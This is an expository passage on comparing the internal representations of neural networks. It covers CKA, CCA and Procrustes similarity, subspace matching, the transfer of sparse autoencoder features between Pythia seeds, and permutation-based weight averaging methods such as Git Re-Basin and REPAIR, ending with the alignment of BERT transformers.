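CCA uses the same sum without the weights λᵢ κⱼ. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another in both layers, it counts 10,000 times as much towards CKA, but the two count equally towards CCA.

To see how much the measures can differ, suppose two layers each have one direction with variance 100 and 99 directions with variance 1, and that there are plenty of inputs. In the first case the layers share only the high-variance direction, and in the second they share only the 99 low-variance ones.

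| Measure | Only the strong direction shared | Only the 99 weak directions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared canonical correlation | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Procrustes similarity is close to the share of total variance that the layers have in common, which is about half in both cases. These numbers are all correct, but a researcher who saw only one entry in a column could reach almost any conclusion about the two layers.

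Something like the first case occurs in trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions two image classifiers shared were mainly the ones with the largest variance. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, as many as there were image classes. Two accurate classifiers must share roughly that many dimensions just to give the same answers. The outlier coordinates of a transformer's residual stream could also dominate CKA, to the extent that their values vary from token to token.

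Whether the weak directions matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. A feature that is 1 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.0001, so removing it would have no visible effect on CKA, even though it would matter a great deal to someone looking for rare features.

Sensitivity to variance can also make CKA too low. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that raw CKA need not be close to 1 even when two networks compute the same function and have the same essential features, because duplicating or rescaling features changes it. For example, if one layer contains s₁ and s₂ once each and another contains ten copies of s₁ and one of s₂, their spans are identical but their CKA is 0.77.

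### Exact subspace matching

Wang and colleagues took a stricter approach, which keeps track of the units. Their approximate matches pair a group of units in one network with a group in the other, allowing each column an error of up to ε times its length. The union of two matches is also a match, so any two layers have a single largest one. A simple procedure finds it:

- Start with all the units of both layers.
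- Remove any unit whose column is too far from the span of the remaining units in the other layer.
- Repeat until no more units have to go.

They also defined a simple match as one that isn't a union of smaller matches. The reordered networks A and C have two simple matches, each pairing one unit with one unit. For a small ε, the rotated networks A and B have only one, which contains all four units. The sizes of the simple matches show how finely the correspondence between two layers can be divided, which neither CKA nor Procrustes distance shows.

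Wang and colleagues trained groups of five image-classification networks, using the VGG and ResNet designs, and calculated what share of the units in each pair of corresponding layers belonged to the largest match. The share was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher in layers near the input and output, which the researchers attributed to the networks having the same input images and output labels. They also noted that the filters near the input have few parameters and so produce low-dimensional spaces. Even in those layers, few of the simple matches were small, so the agreement did not come from single units or small groups with clear counterparts.

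#### The objection

Jeremiah Johnson argued in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019) that these low rates may mean little, because networks can produce the same output with no match in a hidden layer, and because hidden layers with no match can still span isomorphic spaces. He took this isomorphism as a sign of similar structure.

The second reason doesn't work because any two vector spaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic. By this standard, a trained layer is equivalent to a matrix of random numbers with the same rank.

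The first reason is sound, but Johnson's example for it contains an error. He used two small ReLU networks whose outputs are supposed to be zero for the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the second network's output for (1, 1) is (1, 1). A correct example uses two networks that output x for inputs x between −1 and 1. The first has hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and subtracts the second unit from the first. The other has hidden units ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(1 − x) and takes half their difference. The first network's hidden layer spans x and |x|, the other's spans x and a constant, and no groups of their units match exactly. The output uses only x in both cases, so |x| is unused in the first network and the constant is unused in the other.

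Two networks can therefore behave identically even when their match rate is low. A low match rate still shows that their spans differ, and the subspace definition of universality is about spans.

More seriously, the method does not measure partial agreement. The two layers above share only their strong direction, and rotating each layer can spread that direction equally over all 100 units. Half the variance of every unit then comes from the shared signal and half from signals the other network lacks. Each column's distance from the other layer's span is 0.71 times the column's length, so with a tolerance of 0.5 the largest match is empty. Yet their CKA is 0.99. The near-zero match rates of Wang and colleagues and the high CKA scores of Kornblith and colleagues could therefore both accurately describe networks that share a few strong signals and differ in the rest. Wang and colleagues left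 open whether their networks had learned different things or subspace matching was a poor measure of similarity.

### Moving features between language models

A more practical test is whether a tool built for one network works on another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, runs this test with sparse autoencoders on nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

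Such an autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each learned feature is in an activation vector x, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Here b and c are learned constants, each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the stream. Training makes x̂ close to x and penalises the sum of the entries of f, so that most features are inactive on any given token. McCann's autoencoders had 4,096 features, eight times the number of coordinates in the stream.

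The usual measure of success is the explained variance,

EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation vector. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. McCann trained an autoencoder on one seed and applied it to the others at seven points in the network, first directly and then after a Procrustes rotation of the other seed's activations. The table gives the range of averages over the seven points.

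| Result on the other seeds | Without rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of a feature's activations in the two seeds | 0.009 to 0.075 | 0.252 to 0.437 |
| Share of features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8.3% | 15.1% to 50.8% |

Without the rotation, the autoencoder fails on most layers. An explained variance of −2.11 means its squared error is more than three times that of always predicting the average activation. Using one rotation for each layer of each pair of models restores most of the reconstruction accuracy, so much of the difference between models trained from different seeds is a change of axes.

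The recovered explained variance is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. McCann trained a smaller transformer on sequences of brackets and also fed the autoencoder Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The explained variance on this noise was between 0.94 and 0.98 inside the network, even though noise contains no features. An autoencoder with many features can evidently reconstruct almost any data whose variance lies in the right directions, and a Procrustes rotation is very good at aligning variance with those directions.

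The correlations of individual features are more informative, because a feature carries over only if it responds to the same tokens in both models. At the best of the seven points, about half of the features reach a correlation of 0.5 after the rotation, and at the worst, about one in seven do. An average correlation of 0.44 is far above the value without rotation, but a feature with that correlation shares only 19% of its variance with its counterpart. McCann regards the remaining difference as a small, second-order effect. Judging by these correlations, though, much of what individual features do seems specific to one seed, or at least to one seed's autoencoder.

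McCann also tested steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. He built one each for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in one Pythia seed, then applied them to other seeds without rotating them. They disturbed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. This confirms that a direction from one seed means something else in another. McCann recommends rotating the vector first, but this test doesn't show that doing so would produce the intended effect.

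#### Is the rotation random?

McCann claims that the fitted rotations are uniformly random, as they would be if each seed's axes were arbitrary. This bears on the stronger form of the argument about Adam, which predicts that two streams match up to a signed permutation.

One piece of evidence is the distance between the fitted rotation R and the identity matrix I. It averaged 31.99, and the expected value for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is √(2 × 512) = 32.00. But this distance depends only on the diagonal of R:

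‖R − I‖_F² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

A random permutation leaves one coordinate in place on average, so its trace is about 1 and its distance from the identity is about √1,022, or 31.97. The test can't distinguish a random rotation from a random reordering.

The same goes for the eigenvalues of R, which McCann found statistically indistinguishable from those of random rotations. The eigenvalues of a rotation are points on a circle. A permutation consists of cycles, and a cycle of k coordinates contributes k evenly spaced points. A random permutation of 512 coordinates has about seven cycles on average, so the share of its eigenvalues in any arc that starts at angle zero differs from the uniform share by at most about 7/512, or 0.014. McCann's rotations differed from the random ones by 0.007 to 0.010 on a similar scale. A test with 512 points can't detect deviations this small.

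The distance to the nearest permutation is more informative. If the two streams differed only in the order of their coordinates, this distance would be close to zero. If about half of the coordinates also had their signs flipped, a search over ordinary permutations would still match the other half, and the distance would be about 22.6. McCann found 29.6. The formula above, with the permutation in place of the identity, gives an average of 1 − 29.6²/1,024, or 0.144, for the entries of R at the matched positions. In a random rotation, the largest entry in each row averages about 0.134, which corresponds to a distance of 29.8. The fitted rotations are therefore only slightly closer to a permutation than a random rotation is. A few coordinates that match across seeds could account for the difference.

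This result also has a weakness, because the Procrustes formula gives every direction in R the same weight, however little variance it has. Where the two networks share almost no variance, noise determines the rotation. Suppose a permutation matched two streams, but only 50 of the 512 directions varied enough to fix R. The entries of R at the correct positions would then average about 50/512, or 0.10. A search for the best permutation would find a higher average by chance, so it would miss the correct one.

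Another of McCann's experiments suggests that the problem is not that severe. He fitted a rotation between the activations of one layer at an early and a late checkpoint of the same Pythia run. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81. Its diagonal entries average 0.72, so the method can detect preserved coordinates. However, this was a single comparison, and two seeds may share less variance in the weak directions than two checkpoints do.

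Correlating the coordinates directly avoids this difficulty. De Varda and colleagues did this with two Pythia seeds and found only weak matches. Together, the two studies are strong evidence against a signed permutation of the whole stream. They are compatible with a few shared axes and a general rotation of the rest, but they don't establish that the rest is uniformly random.

McCann's broader hypothesis, that the models compute the same function up to a rotation of the stream, also requires the same rotation to work at every depth. He fitted a separate rotation at each of the seven points, and comparing them would be a simple further test. Results from his bracket transformers give some reason to doubt the hypothesis. Even after he searched over all their known symmetries, including rotations of the stream, the weights of different seeds remained far apart. The effect of disabling a component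 in one seed also only loosely predicted the effect in another, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69.

#### Decoders that match too well

One Pythia result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and compared the decoder columns without rotating anything. At the intermediate layers, the average cosine similarity between a column and its best match in another seed was 0.91 to 0.93. If the streams differed by a random rotation, one seed's features should point in random directions relative to another's, and the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.16.

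McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated axes. But an autoencoder's encoder and decoder work in the same space, so if rotating the stream changes the directions the encoder has to read, it also changes the directions the decoder has to write.

The decoder columns may match because all the autoencoders started from the same random weights and training moved the columns only a little. McCann used 65,536 tokens of text for training and evaluation, which is very little for 4,096 features. With eight times as many columns as dimensions, a decoder could reconstruct activations fairly well even if its columns stayed close to their random starting points. The preprint doesn't state how the autoencoders were initialised, so this is a conjecture, but giving each autoencoder its own seed would be an easy way to test it. If the conjecture is right, the figure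 of 0.91 to 0.93 contains no information about the language models, and the low correlations between features after rotation may partly reflect poorly trained autoencoders.

#### Rotations and more general maps

Other researchers have moved features between models with less restrictive maps. McCann cites a 2025 paper in which Chen, Merullo, Pavlick and Stolfo learned affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) between the residual streams of language models of different sizes. They used the maps to transfer the weights of sparse autoencoders, and found that starting a large model's autoencoder from a small model's transferred weights saved a substantial amount of computation in training.

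Unlike a rotation, an affine map can stretch some directions, shrink others, and connect streams with different numbers of coordinates. Its success therefore shows that one model's features are linearly available in another, but not that the features have similar strengths or the same angles between them in both models. A rotation that worked equally well would be evidence that the strengths and angles do match.

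McCann concludes that the best map between two seeds of one architecture is orthogonal, not just affine. His experiments don't show this, because the Procrustes formula returns an orthogonal matrix for any data. Testing the claim would require fitting both an affine map and a rotation to the same activations and comparing them on new text. If individual features agreed much better under the affine map than the 0.25 to 0.44 achieved with the rotation, the two seeds would share more features than the rotation can match, but with different strengths and different angles between them.

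## Matching hidden units so that two networks can be averaged

If the units of two networks correspond, putting them in the same order and averaging the weights should give a network that still performs the task. Averaging is therefore another way to test the correspondence. It is also useful in practice, because the result is a single network of the original size, which takes half the memory and computation of running both networks and combining their predictions. Organisations that can't share their data could also train separate networks and combine the weights.

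### The loss barrier

Let θ_A and θ_B be the lists of all weights and biases of two networks with the same architecture. The networks on the straight line between them are

θ_α = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

for α between 0 and 1, and α = 0.5 gives the plain average. If L(θ) is the loss of a network with weights θ, the loss barrier is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of { L(θ_α) − [(1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B)] }

The part in square brackets is the loss that θ_α would have if the loss changed linearly between the ends of the line. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if B is close to zero. The barrier is never negative because the difference is zero at both ends. It is therefore also zero when the loss stays below the bracketed value everywhere between them.

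Some researchers, including Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, instead subtract the mean of the two endpoint values. The choice matters only if one network is clearly better than the other. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.3 and the loss rises evenly between them, the barrier is 0 by the formula above and 0.1 when the mean is subtracted.

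### Runs that share their early training

Frankle and colleagues trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the error at 30 points along the line between the two copies' weights and counted the copies as connected if the error rose by less than two percentage points.

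When the copies shared only their starting weights, the error along the line between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits. The other networks also had to share some training for the error to stay low.

| Network | Dataset | Share of training in common before the barrier disappears |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | None |
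| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that split later also have less time to diverge. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a full-length training run after every split. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiments.

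The two copies are probably connected because they start with the same order of units and, after the early phase, each unit keeps its role. Independently trained networks have no common order, so *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) obtains connected networks in two ways, either by splitting a single run early in training or by permuting the units of one of two independent networks. Curved paths of low loss between independent networks were already known, but they don't help with averaging, because the average of two networks lies on the straight line between them.

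### Averaging a network with its own reordered copy

A network with two hidden units shows how reordering alone can create a barrier. Let network A compute

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

and let network B be A with its two units swapped. Their weights are

A: W₁ = [1 0; 0 1], W₂ = [1 −1]

B: W₁ = [0 1; 1 0], W₂ = [−1 1]

Both networks compute the same function, but the average of their weights is

W₁ = [½ ½; ½ ½], W₂ = [0 0]

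The outgoing weights cancel, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input. Averaging the incoming weights also makes both hidden units compute ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2), so no choice of outgoing weights could recover the difference between x₁ and x₂.

For positive inputs, the network at position α on the line returns (1 − 2α)²(x₁ − x₂). At α = 1/4, the output is a quarter of the correct value. If the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared difference from f(x), A and B both have a loss of 0 and their average has a loss of 1/6. The height of the barrier is therefore 1/6, which is also the loss of the best constant guess.

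Swapping B's units back before averaging gives two identical sets of weights, and their average is exactly A.

Other symmetries can cause barriers too. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) derives cases in which the barrier between two minima can be arbitrarily high. Rescaling a ReLU unit is enough to produce a very high one. A unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 computes the same function as a unit with weights of 100 and 0.01, but averaging the two gives weights of 50.5 and 0.505, which make the output 25.5 times too large. Two runs of the same training procedure are unlikely to differ this much in scale, but their units will almost certainly be in different orders.

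### The permutation conjecture

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that if a network is wide enough, its hidden units can be reordered so that the loss barrier between the solutions SGD typically finds is close to zero. They called the conjecture bold and reported that extensive experiments had failed to refute it.

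One of their tests compared the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between one trained network and randomly reordered copies of itself. A statistical test found no difference between the two sets, as one would expect if independent networks were reordered copies of each other. But in *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) object that the result would look the same if no reordering could remove the barriers between independent networks.

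Entezari and colleagues also searched for good permutations with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse ordering to avoid getting stuck. The search took several days and brought the barrier close to zero for wide networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, but the barrier grew sharply with depth. They also proved that if two random, untrained networks with two layers are wide enough, there is very probably a permutation that makes the barrier between them small.

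Experiments can support the conjecture but can hardly disprove it. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings of its hidden units, so a failed search may have missed the right one.

### Finding the permutation

Ainsworth and colleagues developed three search methods. All of them leave network A alone and reorder B. Reordering every hidden layer at once, with P_ℓ as the permutation for layer ℓ, changes the weights of B as follows:

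W_ℓ → P_ℓ W_ℓ P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ

The network's inputs and outputs keep their order.

#### Activation matching

Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs units that respond alike. For each layer, it finds the permutation that minimises

‖X_A − X_B Pᵀ‖_F²

This is the Procrustes problem with permutations in place of rotations. It is the same one-to-one assignment used above to match neurons, with the entries of X_AᵀX_B as the scores. Because each pair of units has a fixed score, this is a linear assignment problem.

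Taking the best remaining pair at each step doesn't always solve it. With the scores

[0.9 0.8; 0.8 0.1]

the greedy method takes 0.9 first and has to accept 0.1 for the other pair, a total of 1.0. The other assignment reaches 1.6. Standard algorithms find the best assignment in polynomial time and can treat each layer separately. Ainsworth and colleagues found that correlations worked equally well as scores.

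#### Weight matching

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the permutations that bring B's weights as close as possible to A's in squared distance, which means maximising the sum over all layers of

⟨W_ℓ^A, P_ℓ W_ℓ^B P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results.

With one hidden layer, this is another linear assignment problem. With two or more, some terms contain two unknown permutations. Whether two units in the second hidden layer have similar incoming weights depends on how the units in the first layer are paired, so a pair of units has no fixed score. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard and that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a constant factor of the best one.

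However, if all the other layers are held fixed, the problem for a single layer is a linear assignment again, with the score table

W_ℓ^A P_{ℓ−1} (W_ℓ^B)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}^A)ᵀ P_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1}^B

The first term compares the incoming weights of each unit in A with those of each unit in B, and the second compares their outgoing weights. This leads to a simple procedure, known as coordinate descent:

- Start with B's units in their existing order.
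- Visit the hidden layers in random order, and solve the linear assignment for each one while holding the others fixed.
- Repeat until no layer changes.

The procedure always stops, because the total score never falls and there are finitely many orderings, but it does not necessarily find the best solution. On a single graphics processor, it took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 units and 33 seconds for a ResNet50. In a few tests on a network and a randomly reordered copy, it recovered the exact permutation in three or four passes.

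The outgoing weights matter because incoming weights alone can be misleading. Ainsworth and colleagues give an example of two networks, A and B, each with two hidden layers, that both return approximately their input x. In both, the first layer's two units have incoming weights of, say, 1 and 1.01, but A passes its signal through the first unit of each layer and B through the second. A method that works upwards from the input and compares only incoming weights leaves the first layer's units in place, because they already match. The averaged network then has two routes that each carry about a quarter of the signal, so it returns about x/2. Weight matching swaps one network's units in both layers, so the averaged network returns approximately x.

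Repeated passes of weight matching also improve the averaged network. For two ResNet50s trained on ImageNet, the average classified about 7% of the images correctly after one pass and 51% after repeated passes.

#### Learned matching

The third method chooses the permutation that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. Gradient descent can't do this directly, because permutations change in jumps. Ainsworth and colleagues get around this with a straight-through estimator, which keeps an auxiliary set of weights θ̃ that can take any values. At each step, the method

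- uses weight matching to find the reordering of B closest to θ̃,
- averages this reordered B with A and computes the loss on training data, and
- updates θ̃ with the gradient of that loss, as if θ̃ itself, and not the reordered B, had been in the average.

A small update to θ̃ usually leaves the permutation unchanged, but many updates together can change it. The method starts from θ̃ = θ_A, so its first permutation is the one that weight matching finds. Of the three methods, this one gave the best results by a fairly small margin and required by far the most computation.

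### Wide networks and thin networks

All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST. Ainsworth and colleagues also used weight matching to connect two independently trained ResNet20s on CIFAR-10 with no barrier, which they believed nobody had done before. They had to make the networks wider than standard to do this, and the barrier fell to zero as the width increased. Matching took 194 seconds for the widest ResNet20 for which they report a time, which was 32 times the standard width. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier between two ResNet50s by 67%.

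They offer two explanations for the failures on thin networks. The search may have missed a suitable permutation, or the networks may be related in some other way. They suspect a more general linear relationship, in which a unit in one network corresponds to a mixture of units in the other. If so, the units of thin networks would be related somewhat like the mixed signals in the opening example, which reordering cannot separate.

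Mathematical results on width cover mostly shallow networks. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues cite a proof by Ferbach and colleagues that wide two-layer networks trained with SGD are linearly connected with high probability after their hidden units are reordered. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu find that for two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network, the barrier falls, rises and then falls again as the width grows, a pattern called "double descent".

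Weight matching also failed on networks early in training, on VGG networks trained on MNIST, and on small MNIST networks trained with unsuitable learning rates. It failed on ConvNeXt, a newer type of image classifier, as well. Many of ConvNeXt's filters each process a single channel, which ties the order of one layer's units to the order of the next and leaves few permutations to choose from.

Some pairs of networks can't be connected by any permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks that both label a point positive if x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. One tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse. Each network has two hidden layers of two units, so there are only four ways to reorder it. All four leave a barrier, because reordering units within a layer can't move a test to a different layer. The example doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns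 only solutions that SGD typically finds, but it shows that connectivity depends on which solutions training finds and not just on the architecture.

### Variance collapse

Averages of deep networks often perform badly even when the units are well matched. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) traced this to a loss of variance in the activations.

Consider a unit in the first layer, and let X_A and X_B be the weighted sums entering the matched units in the two networks. The corresponding unit in the averaged network receives (X_A + X_B)/2. If X_A and X_B have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, then

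Var((X_A + X_B)/2) = [(1 + ρ)/2] Var(X_A)

Averaging two matched units keeps what they share but halves the variance of what they don't share. Perfectly matched units (ρ = 1) therefore lose no variance. Jordan and colleagues found that the correlation between matched units is typically only about 0.4, so the averaged unit keeps about 70% of the variance.

The loss of variance probably compounds with depth, although the formula is exact only for the first layer. If every layer kept 70% of the variance it received, about 3% would be left after ten layers. Jordan and colleagues found that in an average of two 35-layer networks, the variance had fallen almost to zero by the last layer. In averaged VGG and ResNet50 networks, it fell more than tenfold. The final layers then produce nearly the same activations for every image, so the network can hardly tell images apart.

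#### Restoring the variance

The REPAIR method rescales and shifts each unit so that its mean and standard deviation are the averages of those in the two original networks:

E[X_α] = (1 − α)E[X_A] + αE[X_B]

sd(X_α) = (1 − α)sd(X_A) + α sd(X_B)

For a first-layer unit with ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, this means multiplying by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. In deeper layers, the method measures the statistics by running about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network. The corrections can be folded into the weights, so the network keeps its original architecture and needs no further training.

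The table shows the accuracy of the average of two matched networks before and after the correction.

| Network | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet20, 8 times standard width, BatchNorm | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet20, 8 times standard width, LayerNorm | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | Below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | Below 1% | 56.5% |
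| ResNet50, double width | ImageNet | Below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet18s reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10, so averaging them lost almost no accuracy. On ImageNet, a barrier of 20.1 percentage points remained for ResNet50 and 12.9 points for the double-width version.

The two ResNet20 rows use different normalisation. LayerNorm recomputes its statistics for every input, which probably prevents the loss of variance from building up across layers. BatchNorm, the usual choice in these networks, stores its statistics during training. After training it rescales and shifts each unit by fixed amounts, so the loss of variance carries over from layer to layer.

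This explains two results that seemed to conflict. In 2020, Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi used a more flexible method, which can match a unit to a weighted sum of several others, but still found a barrier of 16 percentage points between ResNet18s on CIFAR-10. Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between ResNet20s using only permutations, but they had replaced BatchNorm with LayerNorm. Their ImageNet networks did use BatchNorm, and they recalculated its statistics after averaging, which has much the same effect as REPAIR.

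A corrected network no longer lies on the straight line between the two original networks, so its low loss is only indirect support for the permutation conjecture. Jordan and colleagues say that some correction of this kind appears necessary at practical widths unless the networks use LayerNorm.

#### Networks trained on different data

Both groups also averaged networks trained on different data. They divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, so that one network saw 80% of the images from the first 50 classes and 20% of the rest, while the other saw the remaining images. After matching the networks, Ainsworth and colleagues found that the best average had a lower test loss than either network, but not a higher accuracy. Combining the two networks' predictions or training one network on all the data worked better than averaging. Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment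 with REPAIR and lowered the loss of the best average from 1.73 to 1.30, partly because their BatchNorm networks were better to begin with.

### Reordering to avoid interference

Permutations can also serve a different purpose. Instead of pairing similar units, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, arrange B's units so that the two networks disturb each other as little as possible. If a_A and a_B are the activations of a layer, and W_A and W_B are the weights that read them in the next layer, they look for a permutation P that brings both

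W_A P a_B and W_B Pᵀ a_A

close to zero. Each network's weights then mostly ignore the other network's signals.

Suppose both quantities are exactly zero, and add the weights of A and the reordered B instead of averaging them. The next layer receives

(W_A + W_B Pᵀ)(a_A + P a_B) = W_A a_A + W_B a_B

because the cross terms vanish and PᵀP is the identity. (The outputs on the right also need reordering if the next layer has a permutation of its own.) As long as the ReLU of this sum is close to the sum of the two ReLUs, which earlier experiments suggest is often roughly true, both computations continue side by side. The final output is the sum of the two networks' outputs. Averaging the weights would halve the signal at every layer, which is why Ito and colleagues add them.

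The method merged a network trained on MNIST with one trained on photographs of clothing, and two classifiers trained on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 classes. Weight matching worked poorly in both cases, as one might expect when the networks have learned different things. Searching for permutations also made this kind of merging possible in narrower networks. Earlier work, which did not reorder the units, had achieved it only in very wide ones.

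### One pair or many networks

Most of these experiments align one pair of networks at a time. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish what such experiments can show from a stronger claim:

- **Weak connectivity** means that for any two networks A and B in a set, some permutation of B removes the barrier to A. B may need a different permutation for each partner.
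- **Strong connectivity** means that each network has one permutation of its own, and once all of them have been applied, there is no barrier between any two networks.

Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity. If P_A and P_B are the two networks' own permutations, applying P_B to B and then the inverse of P_A connects B to the original A. The reverse doesn't follow, because correlation between units isn't transitive. Suppose a unit in A and a unit in B carry uncorrelated signals s₁ and s₂, and a unit in C carries (s₁ + s₂)/√2. The unit in C has a correlation of 0.71 with each of the others, so both might be matched to it even though they are uncorrelated with each other.

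Averaging three or more networks requires strong connectivity, or something close to it. The conjecture of Entezari and colleagues was about strong connectivity, but Sharma and colleagues point out that its formal statement requires even more. Each network must have a single reordering that connects it to all the other typical solutions without reordering them. In the two-unit example, neither order of the units meets this requirement, because there is a barrier between the two orders. This example does not refute the conjecture, which covers only wide networks.

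#### Three or more networks

Sharma and colleagues tested strong connectivity by training three networks, A, B and C. They aligned A and B separately with C, then measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. In VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the barrier fell as the networks became wider. It remained much higher than when they aligned A and B directly, though better search methods might narrow the gap. They regard the drop with width as the first evidence that strong connectivity may be possible in very wide networks.

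Ainsworth and colleagues had already averaged more than two networks, using a version of weight matching that reorders them all together. They merged five small MNIST networks into one with a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the originals. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.3% compared with 98.5% to 98.7%. They also merged 32 networks, each trained on a random half of MNIST, and the merged network's confidence matched its accuracy about as well as an ensemble's did when it combined all 32. The results are encouraging, but MNIST is an easy task on which even pairs of fairly narrow networks can be connected.

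#### One permutation for a whole training run

The evidence is better for an intermediate claim, that one permutation aligns two networks throughout training. Sharma and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks with LayerNorm on CIFAR-10, found a permutation that matched them at the end of training, and applied it to earlier checkpoints. The barrier between the trained networks was about 70 percentage points without the permutation, but with it the barrier was between 3 and 8 points at every stage of training.

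This changes the interpretation of one failure of *Git Re-Basin*. Weight matching finds no good permutation for networks early in training, but one exists, and matching the networks at the end of training finds it. Weight matching relies heavily on large weights, which develop late. Activation matching was generally more robust.

Sharma and colleagues copied both networks during training and finished training the copies with new data orders. For copies made after about five epochs (passes through the training data), the permutation that aligned the original networks also aligned the copies of one with the copies of the other. The permutation therefore doesn't depend on the exact weights at which either run ended.

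Researchers can often remove most of a network's weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrain the network to full accuracy, but finding which weights to keep takes many rounds of pruning and retraining. Sharma and colleagues did this for one network, then transferred the choice of weights to a second network using the permutation that matched their hidden units. The second network reached full accuracy with about 7% of its weights. Without the permutation, the same choice of weights failed at every level of pruning.

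## Aligning transformers with rotations as well as permutations

In fully connected and convolutional networks, the matching methods described so far only had to find the right order of units. A transformer also has a residual stream that can be rotated and attention heads whose internal coordinates can be changed freely. Reordering alone left high loss barriers between independently trained transformers. The barriers fell much further when researchers also fitted rotations and trained them to make the averaged network perform well.

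### Reordering alone

In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) matched five versions of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words. The versions differed only in their starting weights and data order. For each of the ten pairs, Verma and Elbayad correlated the two models' activations on 100,000 sentences from books and reordered one model's units to match the other's.

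Feed-forward layers needed no new method. In an attention layer, a valid permutation has to keep the coordinates of each head together, so they matched in two stages:

- For every head in one model and every head in the other, find the best one-to-one assignment of their coordinates and record its total correlation.
- Use these totals as scores in a second assignment, which pairs the heads themselves.

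Matching both kinds of layer reduced the perplexity at the midpoint almost sevenfold, but a high barrier remained. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) The table shows the barrier for several treatments of attention, all with matched feed-forward layers.

| Treatment of attention | Loss barrier |
|---|---|
| Left in its original order | 4.31 |
| Coordinates reordered within each head, heads left in order | 4.13 |
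| Coordinates reordered without regard to heads | 3.97 |
| Heads reordered, and coordinates within them | 3.71 |

The standard errors are between 0.20 and 0.25, so the ranking of the middle two rows is uncertain. Ignoring the heads also changes the function the network computes.

#### Permuting the stream made things worse

All layers share the residual stream, so the whole network must use the same permutation for it. Verma and Elbayad chose this permutation by correlating the stream's coordinates after the embedding, after the last layer, or at all depths together. Reordering only the stream gave a barrier between 7.34 and 7.58, compared with 4.95 when the stream was left in its original order.

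Matching by correlation did surprisingly badly, worse than leaving the coordinates in their existing order. That order is arbitrary in two independently trained models, so keeping it amounts to choosing a permutation at random. Verma and Elbayad suggest that the small number of available permutations is to blame, but using a separate permutation at each depth, which breaks the network's function, raised the barrier further, to 9.38. Reordering the stream without matching the heads and neurons may also do harm. When they matched everything together in models fine-tuned for particular tasks, including the stream helped slightly.

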